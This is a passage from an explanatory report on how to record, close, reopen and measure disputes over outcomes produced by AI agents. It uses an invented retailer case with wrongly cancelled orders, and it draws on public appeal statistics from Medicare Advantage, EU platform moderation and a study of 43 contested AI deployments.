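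| Position of each party | Accepts; accepts in part; disputes; no response | Each party for itself | A short, dated statement |

The case stays open until the ruling, the remedy and the corrective action all have final results. "Pending", "owed", "undecided", "planned" and "in place" aren't final. A party's position never keeps a case open, because otherwise anyone could prevent closure by continuing to object.

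A case can close after a refusal, but the word "closed" should never appear without its accompanying entries. A reader who sees "Closed: remedy complete, corrective action refused" knows that the fault may happen again. "No response" and "accepts" are separate entries, because a customer who ignores an email hasn't agreed to anything.

The planned date for a corrective action should be hard to change, or a manager can postpone it every month. Wray proposed that each recommendation to a federal agency have a target date that could be changed only with the inspector general's agreement. The same rule would work here, with the reviewer in place of the inspector general.

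Party statements can also cause harm, such as when a customer names an employee or a supplier reveals the customer's address. The reviewer may remove private information but shouldn't soften the argument, and should mark any removal in the record. VulDB also sensibly advises keeping a statement short and professional.

This is a lot of detail for a simple complaint, such as a late parcel, but a clerk can fill in the fields in a minute, and most parties will have nothing to add. The scheme is worth the effort when the remedy and the fix proceed at different speeds or when the parties can't agree.

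### The invented case on 16 March

The customer also asked for payment for three hours spent on the phone. The reviewers considered this on 11 March and decided that the retailer didn't owe it. The record now looks like this, with every detail invented:

| Field | Entry for case C-204 |
|---|---|
| Ruling | Partly overturned on 4 March. The address change stands, but the cancellation and the refund do not. The email failed the standard, with one reviewer dissenting. |
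| Remedy | Complete on 10 March. The courier delivered the goods to the new address, the payment provider shows one charge of $240, and the retailer sent a corrected email and paid $35 for the rental. The customer confirmed all of this. |
| Corrective action | In place in part. The agent can no longer cancel or refund an order during an address change, and a tester confirmed the block on 13 March. The manager of the order system must finish the label function by 20 March. |
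| Customer's position | Accepts in part. "I got my order, but I should have been paid for the time I spent fixing your mistake." |
| Retailer's position | Accepts the ruling. |
| Position of the firm that built the agent | Disputes that its agent was at fault. "The retailer's address tool gave a misleading warning." |
| Overall status | Open |

The customer's view should begin with the remedy, so they know they don't have to do anything else. The manager's view should begin with the unfinished function and its date. If another agent later finds a note that the customer "cancelled an order in March", the ruling shows that the customer didn't cancel it.

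Suppose the label function passes its tests on 19 March. Someone outside the order system team enters "verified", and the case closes with two disagreements still on record. The firm's objection may prove useful later, because if the same tool misleads another agent next year, an investigator will find that someone had already blamed it.

The other customers whose orders the agent cancelled need their own rulings and remedies, but the retailer needs only one record of the corrective action, linked to every case. Otherwise staff might mark the action as verified in one case and leave it marked as planned in the others.

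### When to reopen a case

Closure means that the retailer plans to do nothing more, and later facts can make that a bad plan. DOE OIG, the inspector general's office for the US Department of Energy, can move a recommendation from "resolved" back to "unresolved" if the agency isn't making enough progress. A similar rule for agent disputes could allow reopening on these grounds:

- New evidence could have changed the ruling, and the person who has it couldn't reasonably have produced it earlier.
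- The remedy failed afterwards, for example because the retailer accidentally charged the customer a second time.
- The same failure happened again, or a software update undid the fix.
- The evidence for closure was false, or it concerned a different order or model version.
- A reviewer had a conflict of interest that the parties didn't know about.

Disagreement alone isn't enough to reopen a closed case, because the party's statement already records it. A change of policy isn't enough either. The CVE rules forbid applying rule changes retroactively to published records, and a retailer that tightens its criteria in June shouldn't have to review every address change from March. If the old policy was unfair, the retailer can still choose to compensate people.

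Anyone with a stake in the case should be able to ask to have it reopened, and should need to show only a serious possibility of error, the standard that applied to the original challenge. The reviewer then reopens only the field that the new facts affect. If the fault returns in April, the corrective action goes back to "planned", but the customer's remedy stays complete. The earlier closure stays in the log with its date, as with any other correction.

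A time limit makes sense for the ruling and the remedy, because the retailer can't keep detailed evidence forever. Like the deadline for objecting, it should start when the person could have discovered the new facts. The corrective action needs no time limit, since a fault that returns after three years harms the next customer just as much.

### Who should be allowed to close a case

Letting the party at fault close a case has practical advantages. The retailer knows its systems, holds the records and can close a case the day the money arrives. A small error doesn't need outside review if the customer is satisfied. If an outside body had to approve every corrected delivery address, customers would probably wait longer and the retailer would have less money for repairs.

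But the retailer also benefits from closing cases early, and the federal experience gives reason to worry. The agencies in the 1992 review closed recommendations about their own failings. More recently, *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog group POGO, examined whether 19 major agencies had followed a law on reporting their own open recommendations. By fiscal year 2022, only four fully complied. Failing to report open work differs from closing it falsely, but both give outsiders too favourable a picture.

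An independent body can refuse to call a bad response acceptable, as the NTSB did nine times in 2025, but it may be unable to do much more. The CSB's recommendations, for instance, aren't mandatory, so it can close a case as unacceptable while the hazard remains. Independent bodies also depend on documents from the organisation they are judging, and they can be slow.

Independence doesn't prevent a backlog either. In 2015, Wray found that the inspector general for the US health department still listed two open recommendations from the 1990s. Keeping an unresolved recommendation open is better than falsely marking it closed, but Wray also observed that agencies faced no practical sanction for missing their deadlines.

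An owner's decision to close a case about its own record is most doubtful when the owner also denies that there was a problem. The CVE Board discussed a case in which a software supplier that assigns its own CVE numbers disagreed with another numbering authority about whether a flaw existed. The other authority, which was acting for a researcher, took the dispute to MITRE, the organisation that helps run the program, and eventually published a record itself. Without someone above the supplier, its view would probably have been the only one in the catalogue. MITRE is an imperfect referee because it is also the program's secretariat and a numbering authority of last resort.

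Inspectors general offer a compromise. They work inside the agency and have access to its records, but they must send their recommendations to Congress and post them online within three days. At the Department of Energy, the Office of Inspector General, not the department's managers, decides whether the department has done enough to close a recommendation. A large company could give its internal auditors a similar role, with direct access to the board and permission to publish their disagreements. A small company could pay an outside reviewer for the few cases that need one.

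Admissions deserve different treatment from denials. Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities should generally agree when a supplier says its own product has a vulnerability, since a supplier has little reason to invent one. Similarly, the retailer should be free to admit an error or reopen a case by itself, but not to close a case alone if the customer objects.

The retailer could reasonably close a case by itself if the loss was small, the customer has confirmed the remedy, and nobody disputes the fix. Someone independent should make the decision when the customer objects, when the retailer chose to take no corrective action, or when the loss was serious and the customer hasn't replied. If people could be badly hurt, a body outside the company should decide. The $240 order wouldn't need an outside body. But the agent cancelled 34 orders and the firm that built it disputes the cause, so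 the retailer's internal auditors should check the evidence before anyone closes the corrective action.

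## Measuring whether the procedure works

The retailer in the invented case can handle one complaint well from start to finish and still not know whether its procedure works. A fault affected 34 orders, but only one customer complained. The reviewers agreed with that customer, so the overturn rate for this fault was 100%, even though the complaint itself revealed only 1 of the 34 mistakes.

### What each measure can hide

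| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | Challenges divided by all outcomes | A low rate may mean good work, or that people don't know they can object |
| Overturn rate | Outcomes changed on review divided by outcomes reviewed | Every mistake that nobody challenged |
| Time to ruling | From the objection to the decision | Cases that are still waiting |
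| Time to remedy | From the objection to the completed repair | Remedies that the company owes but never provides |
| Share reopened | Reopened cases divided by closed cases | Bad closures, if reopening a case is difficult |
| Recurrence | Repeats of a failure after its fix, per 1,000 similar tasks | Repeats that staff record under another name |
| Share closed without action | Cases closed with no remedy and no corrective action, divided by closed cases | Whether the challenges were baseless or the company refused to act |

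The time to a ruling can be much shorter than the time to a complete remedy. In the invented case, the customer waited about seven hours for the ruling but six days for the complete remedy. A company that publishes only its time to ruling will seem much faster than it is for the customer.

Averages also leave out unfinished cases. Suppose a company receives ten challenges, decides eight of them in two days each, and still hasn't decided the other two after 60 days. Its average time to ruling is two days. It would be more honest to report that it decided 80% of the challenges within 60 days.

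### The trap in the overturn rate

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outcomes, of which 500 are wrong. People challenge 100 outcomes, and the reviewers, who make no mistakes in this example, overturn 80:

| | Challenged | Not challenged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Sound | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The overturn rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The error rate is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The procedure caught 80 of the 500 errors, or 16%.

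People mostly challenge outcomes when they notice a problem, care about it and expect to win, so the challenged outcomes aren't a random sample. A critic therefore can't infer from the 80% alone that the agent is nearly always wrong, nor can the company infer from 80 confirmed errors in 10,000 outcomes that the agent's error rate is only 0.8%.

A falling overturn rate can be a good sign. If the company starts sending clear notices, people might challenge 600 outcomes and win 300 times. The overturn rate would drop to 50%, but the share of errors the procedure catches would be up to 60%.

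### Estimating the errors nobody challenged

To estimate the error rate, the company can pick 400 of the 10,000 outcomes at random and review each one against the acceptance criteria, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose the reviewers find 20 errors, which is 5%. The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary from one random sample to another, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011

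The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the true error rate is plausibly between 3% and 7%, or roughly 300 to 700 errors among the 10,000 outcomes. The procedure caught 80 of them, which is somewhere between 11% and 28%. This range is wide, but it shows that the procedure misses most errors.

At 20 minutes per review, the sample takes about 133 hours. Halving the width of the range would require 1,600 reviews.

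The range accounts only for chance in choosing the sample. If the reviewers miss half of the errors they look at, the true rate is nearer 10%. This is realistic, since participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed more than half of the silent defects. Reviewers can also reject sound work. If they reject 2% of it, about 8 of the 20 "errors" are false alarms. Planting cases with known verdicts among those under review would show how often reviewers make each mistake.

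A random sample is also likely to miss rare disasters. If 5 of the 10,000 outcomes caused serious harm, a sample of 400 would miss all five about 82% of the time. The company should therefore check a larger share of its riskiest tasks, such as large payments, and calculate their error rate separately.

### Figures from health insurance and online platforms

Public figures exist for two large appeal systems, but no comparable ones exist for agents. The first system covers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the standard US public insurance for older and disabled people. These plans often require approval before treatment, and patients or their doctors can appeal a refusal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives detailed counts. KFF's *Prior Authorization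 Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds newer but less complete data.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a social media platform's decision to remove a post, leave it up or suspend an account. They can appeal to the platform or go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) has totals for both routes, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one large dispute body.

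| System and period | Decisions or disputes it started with | Challenges reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million denials among 52.8 million requests | About 470,000 | 80.7%, wholly or partly |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, largest insurers | 12% of standard requests denied | No count | 67% |
| Platforms' own appeals in the EU, about two years | No count in the Commission's summary | 165 million | 30% |
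| EU dispute bodies, first half of 2025 | No count in the Commission's summary | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 12,400 eligible disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

In 2024, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded, which reversed about 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong. An overturned denial isn't always a mistake by the first reviewer. KFF points out that an insurer may have refused a request because a document was missing and approved it once the doctor sent the document.

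The fall in the overturn rate from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that insurers became stricter on appeal. The 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. The rules also required insurers to publish percentages but not counts, and KFF weighted the insurers by their number of members. Without counts, a reported overturn rate of 0% could mean that an insurer rejected every appeal or received none.

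Percentages without counts can mislead in another way. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance both issued about 13 denials per 100 members, but UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%. The percentages make Elevance look three times as generous because it handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth handled 1.0.

Appeals Centre Europe's 59% overturn rate omits 7,378 *default decisions*, which the Centre made in the user's favour, mostly because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. Counting these as overturned would raise the rate to 88%. The Centre sensibly reports them separately, since nobody had reviewed whether the platform was right.

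The overturn rate also depends on the mix of cases. About half of the disputes the Centre reviewed concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up. The Centre overturned 70% of those decisions and 48% of the rest. If a few campaign groups had filed fewer reports of hate speech, the overall rate would probably have been lower, even if the platforms had moderated in the same way.

None of these rates can be used as an agent's error rate. They don't separate decisions by AI from decisions by people, and most concern a single refusal or removal rather than a long series of actions. They also mostly reveal errors that hurt someone who can appeal. A patient won't appeal an approval that the insurer should have refused, and a customer is unlikely to report an agent that refunds too much.

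The figures show that most decisions can go unappealed even when the stakes are high. Patients who don't challenge a denial may go without treatment, so it would be surprising if customers, who have less at stake, reported most wrong orders.

### Winning without getting the remedy

Winning a dispute helps the challenger only if the company acts on the result. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) compares five of the EU's dispute bodies. At User Rights, one of the five, 84.4% of concluded cases ended with a finding that the platform's decision was unjustified. But the final treatment of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta.

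Two User Rights employees co-wrote the article, and the organisation has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. The 84.4% figure also includes decisions made without a full review. Of the disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the complainant's favour.

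RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported a much better figure for Meta. Among the cases in which Meta had responded, it had carried out about half of Appeals Centre Europe's overturn decisions, or around 100, by the end of August 2025. A company should calculate its remedy rate from every ruling that requires a remedy, and count those it hasn't responded to as not remedied.

### What happened in 43 disputes over AI

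Appeal statistics don't cover people who had to go to court, complain to a regulator or protest. Pi, Lichner and colleagues studied such disputes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", which returned 296 results, and added cases from academic studies and the news. After removing duplicates and screening the search results, they had 87 candidate cases.

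The researchers kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped collecting when new cases no longer added anything to their categories. This left 43 cases. One researcher coded all of them and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found more evidence, and settled the disagreements by discussion.

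The labels in their case table add up as follows. A case can have several labels:

| Result | Cases out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Restitution, such as restored benefits or corrected grades | 5 |
| Compensation | 6 |
| Repair of the system | 5 |
| Withdrawal of the system or project | 16 |
| Change in policy or in how an institution works | 15 |
| Symbolic change or none | 6 |
| Still in progress | 16, including 7 with no other result |

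In this collection, only seven cases led to restitution or compensation for the people harmed. Organisations withdrew the system in more than twice as many.

Some labels are doubtful. The table lists restitution and compensation for an unpaid-wages case involving McDonald's, but the proceedings are continuing, according to the case description. It also records a repair in a dispute over Google's search suggestions, although the parties never disclosed the terms of their agreement. Correcting a few labels wouldn't change the overall pattern much.

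The counts aren't success rates for ordinary complaints, because Pi and colleagues chose publicly visible cases and wanted variety rather than a representative sample. Most of the cases concern scoring tools, chatbots, surveillance or training data, not agents. Some, such as residents opposing a data centre, don't involve a wrong outcome.

The collection is more useful for showing how long a remedy can take. In 2012, people in Idaho sued over a tool that set their budgets for care under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A settlement in 2017 required the state to replace the tool. In March 2025, a court held the responsible department in contempt over the delays, and by 2026 the state still hadn't finished replacing it. An evaluator who measured only the time to settlement would have left out more than half of the dispute.

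### How each side can distort the numbers

A company can improve its figures most easily by receiving fewer challenges. It can hide the form, demand proof at the start, charge a high filing fee or fail to tell people that they have a right to object. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) accuses platforms of keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", although the law requires them to inform users.

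Discrediting challengers has a similar effect. According to Pi and colleagues, an executive at NEDA, a US charity for people with eating disorders, accused a user of inventing a complaint about harmful advice from the charity's chatbot. The charity admitted the problem only after public pressure and further evidence.

A manager with a target for fast rulings may close cases early or ask the customer for one more document to pause the time count. Someone outside the manager's team should contact a random sample of people whose cases have closed and ask whether they received what the record says they did. The same person should check a sample of challenges that staff refused to register, since the overturn rate excludes them.

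Challengers can cheat too. A customer who asked the agent to cancel an order might later deny having asked, to get a free replacement. If the company pays every small claim without investigating, its overturn rate rises even when the agent did nothing wrong. It should count such goodwill payments separately.

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must warn people who frequently file obviously baseless complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a time. A company that uses agents could adopt a similar rule, but a reviewer should confirm each suspension. Otherwise, the company could silence a customer whose many complaints are all justified.

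AI also makes it easy to write thousands of challenges. There is little public data on how often this happens, but the earlier example can show the possible effect. Suppose a program challenges 2,000 of the 9,900 undisputed outcomes, chosen at random, and about 85 of those are wrong. Reviewers now overturn about 165 of 2,100 outcomes, so the overturn rate falls from 80% to 8%. The procedure catches twice as many errors as before, but at 20 minutes per review the extra work takes 667 hours, and people with real losses wait longer.

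The company should allow machine-written challenges, because AI can help people who write poorly or don't speak the company's language. It should require each challenge to concern a real action and to come from someone the action affected, or from a person acting for them. It can merge duplicate challenges to the same action and review urgent losses first. It should also report its figures with and without bulk filings, so that a flood of them can't make a bad agent look reliable.

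### Should companies publish their results?

A public register of appeals would let people compare companies and notice when many customers report the same fault. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends one that includes outcomes and any rule changes that followed. Recording the changes matters because an organisation can run an impressive appeals process that never affects how it behaves.

In health insurance, published data has led to action. In 2025, Massachusetts required insurers to submit counts of their approval decisions for each type of service. KFF reports that the state published its analysis in 2026 and then banned advance approval for a wide variety of services, including some that were often requested and usually approved. A register for agents could similarly show which tasks need an approval step and which are only delayed by it.

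The EU already has a large register of first decisions. Platforms must give reasons when they restrict content, and *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how these reasons go automatically into a public database. This shows that decisions can be published on a huge scale. But early studies found inconsistencies in the entries, and a list of first decisions can't show which ones were wrong.

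Privacy is the most serious objection to a public register. An entry about a cancelled wheelchair part in a small town could identify the customer even without a name. Sharing full case files is harder still. YouTube told Courthouse News that it wouldn't give Appeals Centre Europe user data without an agreement that complied with EU privacy law. Instead of full case files, a register could contain totals, with very small numbers left out, and a selection of anonymised rulings like those User Rights publishes.

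The totals should cost little if the company already records each case's ruling, remedy and corrective action separately. Random re-reviews cost more. A small firm could check 100 outcomes a year, but if it found 5 errors, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. It would be reasonable to exempt small firms from publishing an error rate unless their agents can cause serious harm.

Publication can also make the more open company look worse, because a retailer that tells every customer how to object will report more challenges than a competitor that hides the form. To make the comparison fair, both should use the same definitions and publish the error rate from a random re-review, along with the number of outcomes, challenges, rulings and completed remedies. KFF found that insurers' published data was difficult for patients to use because the formats differed and some of the data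 was hard to find.
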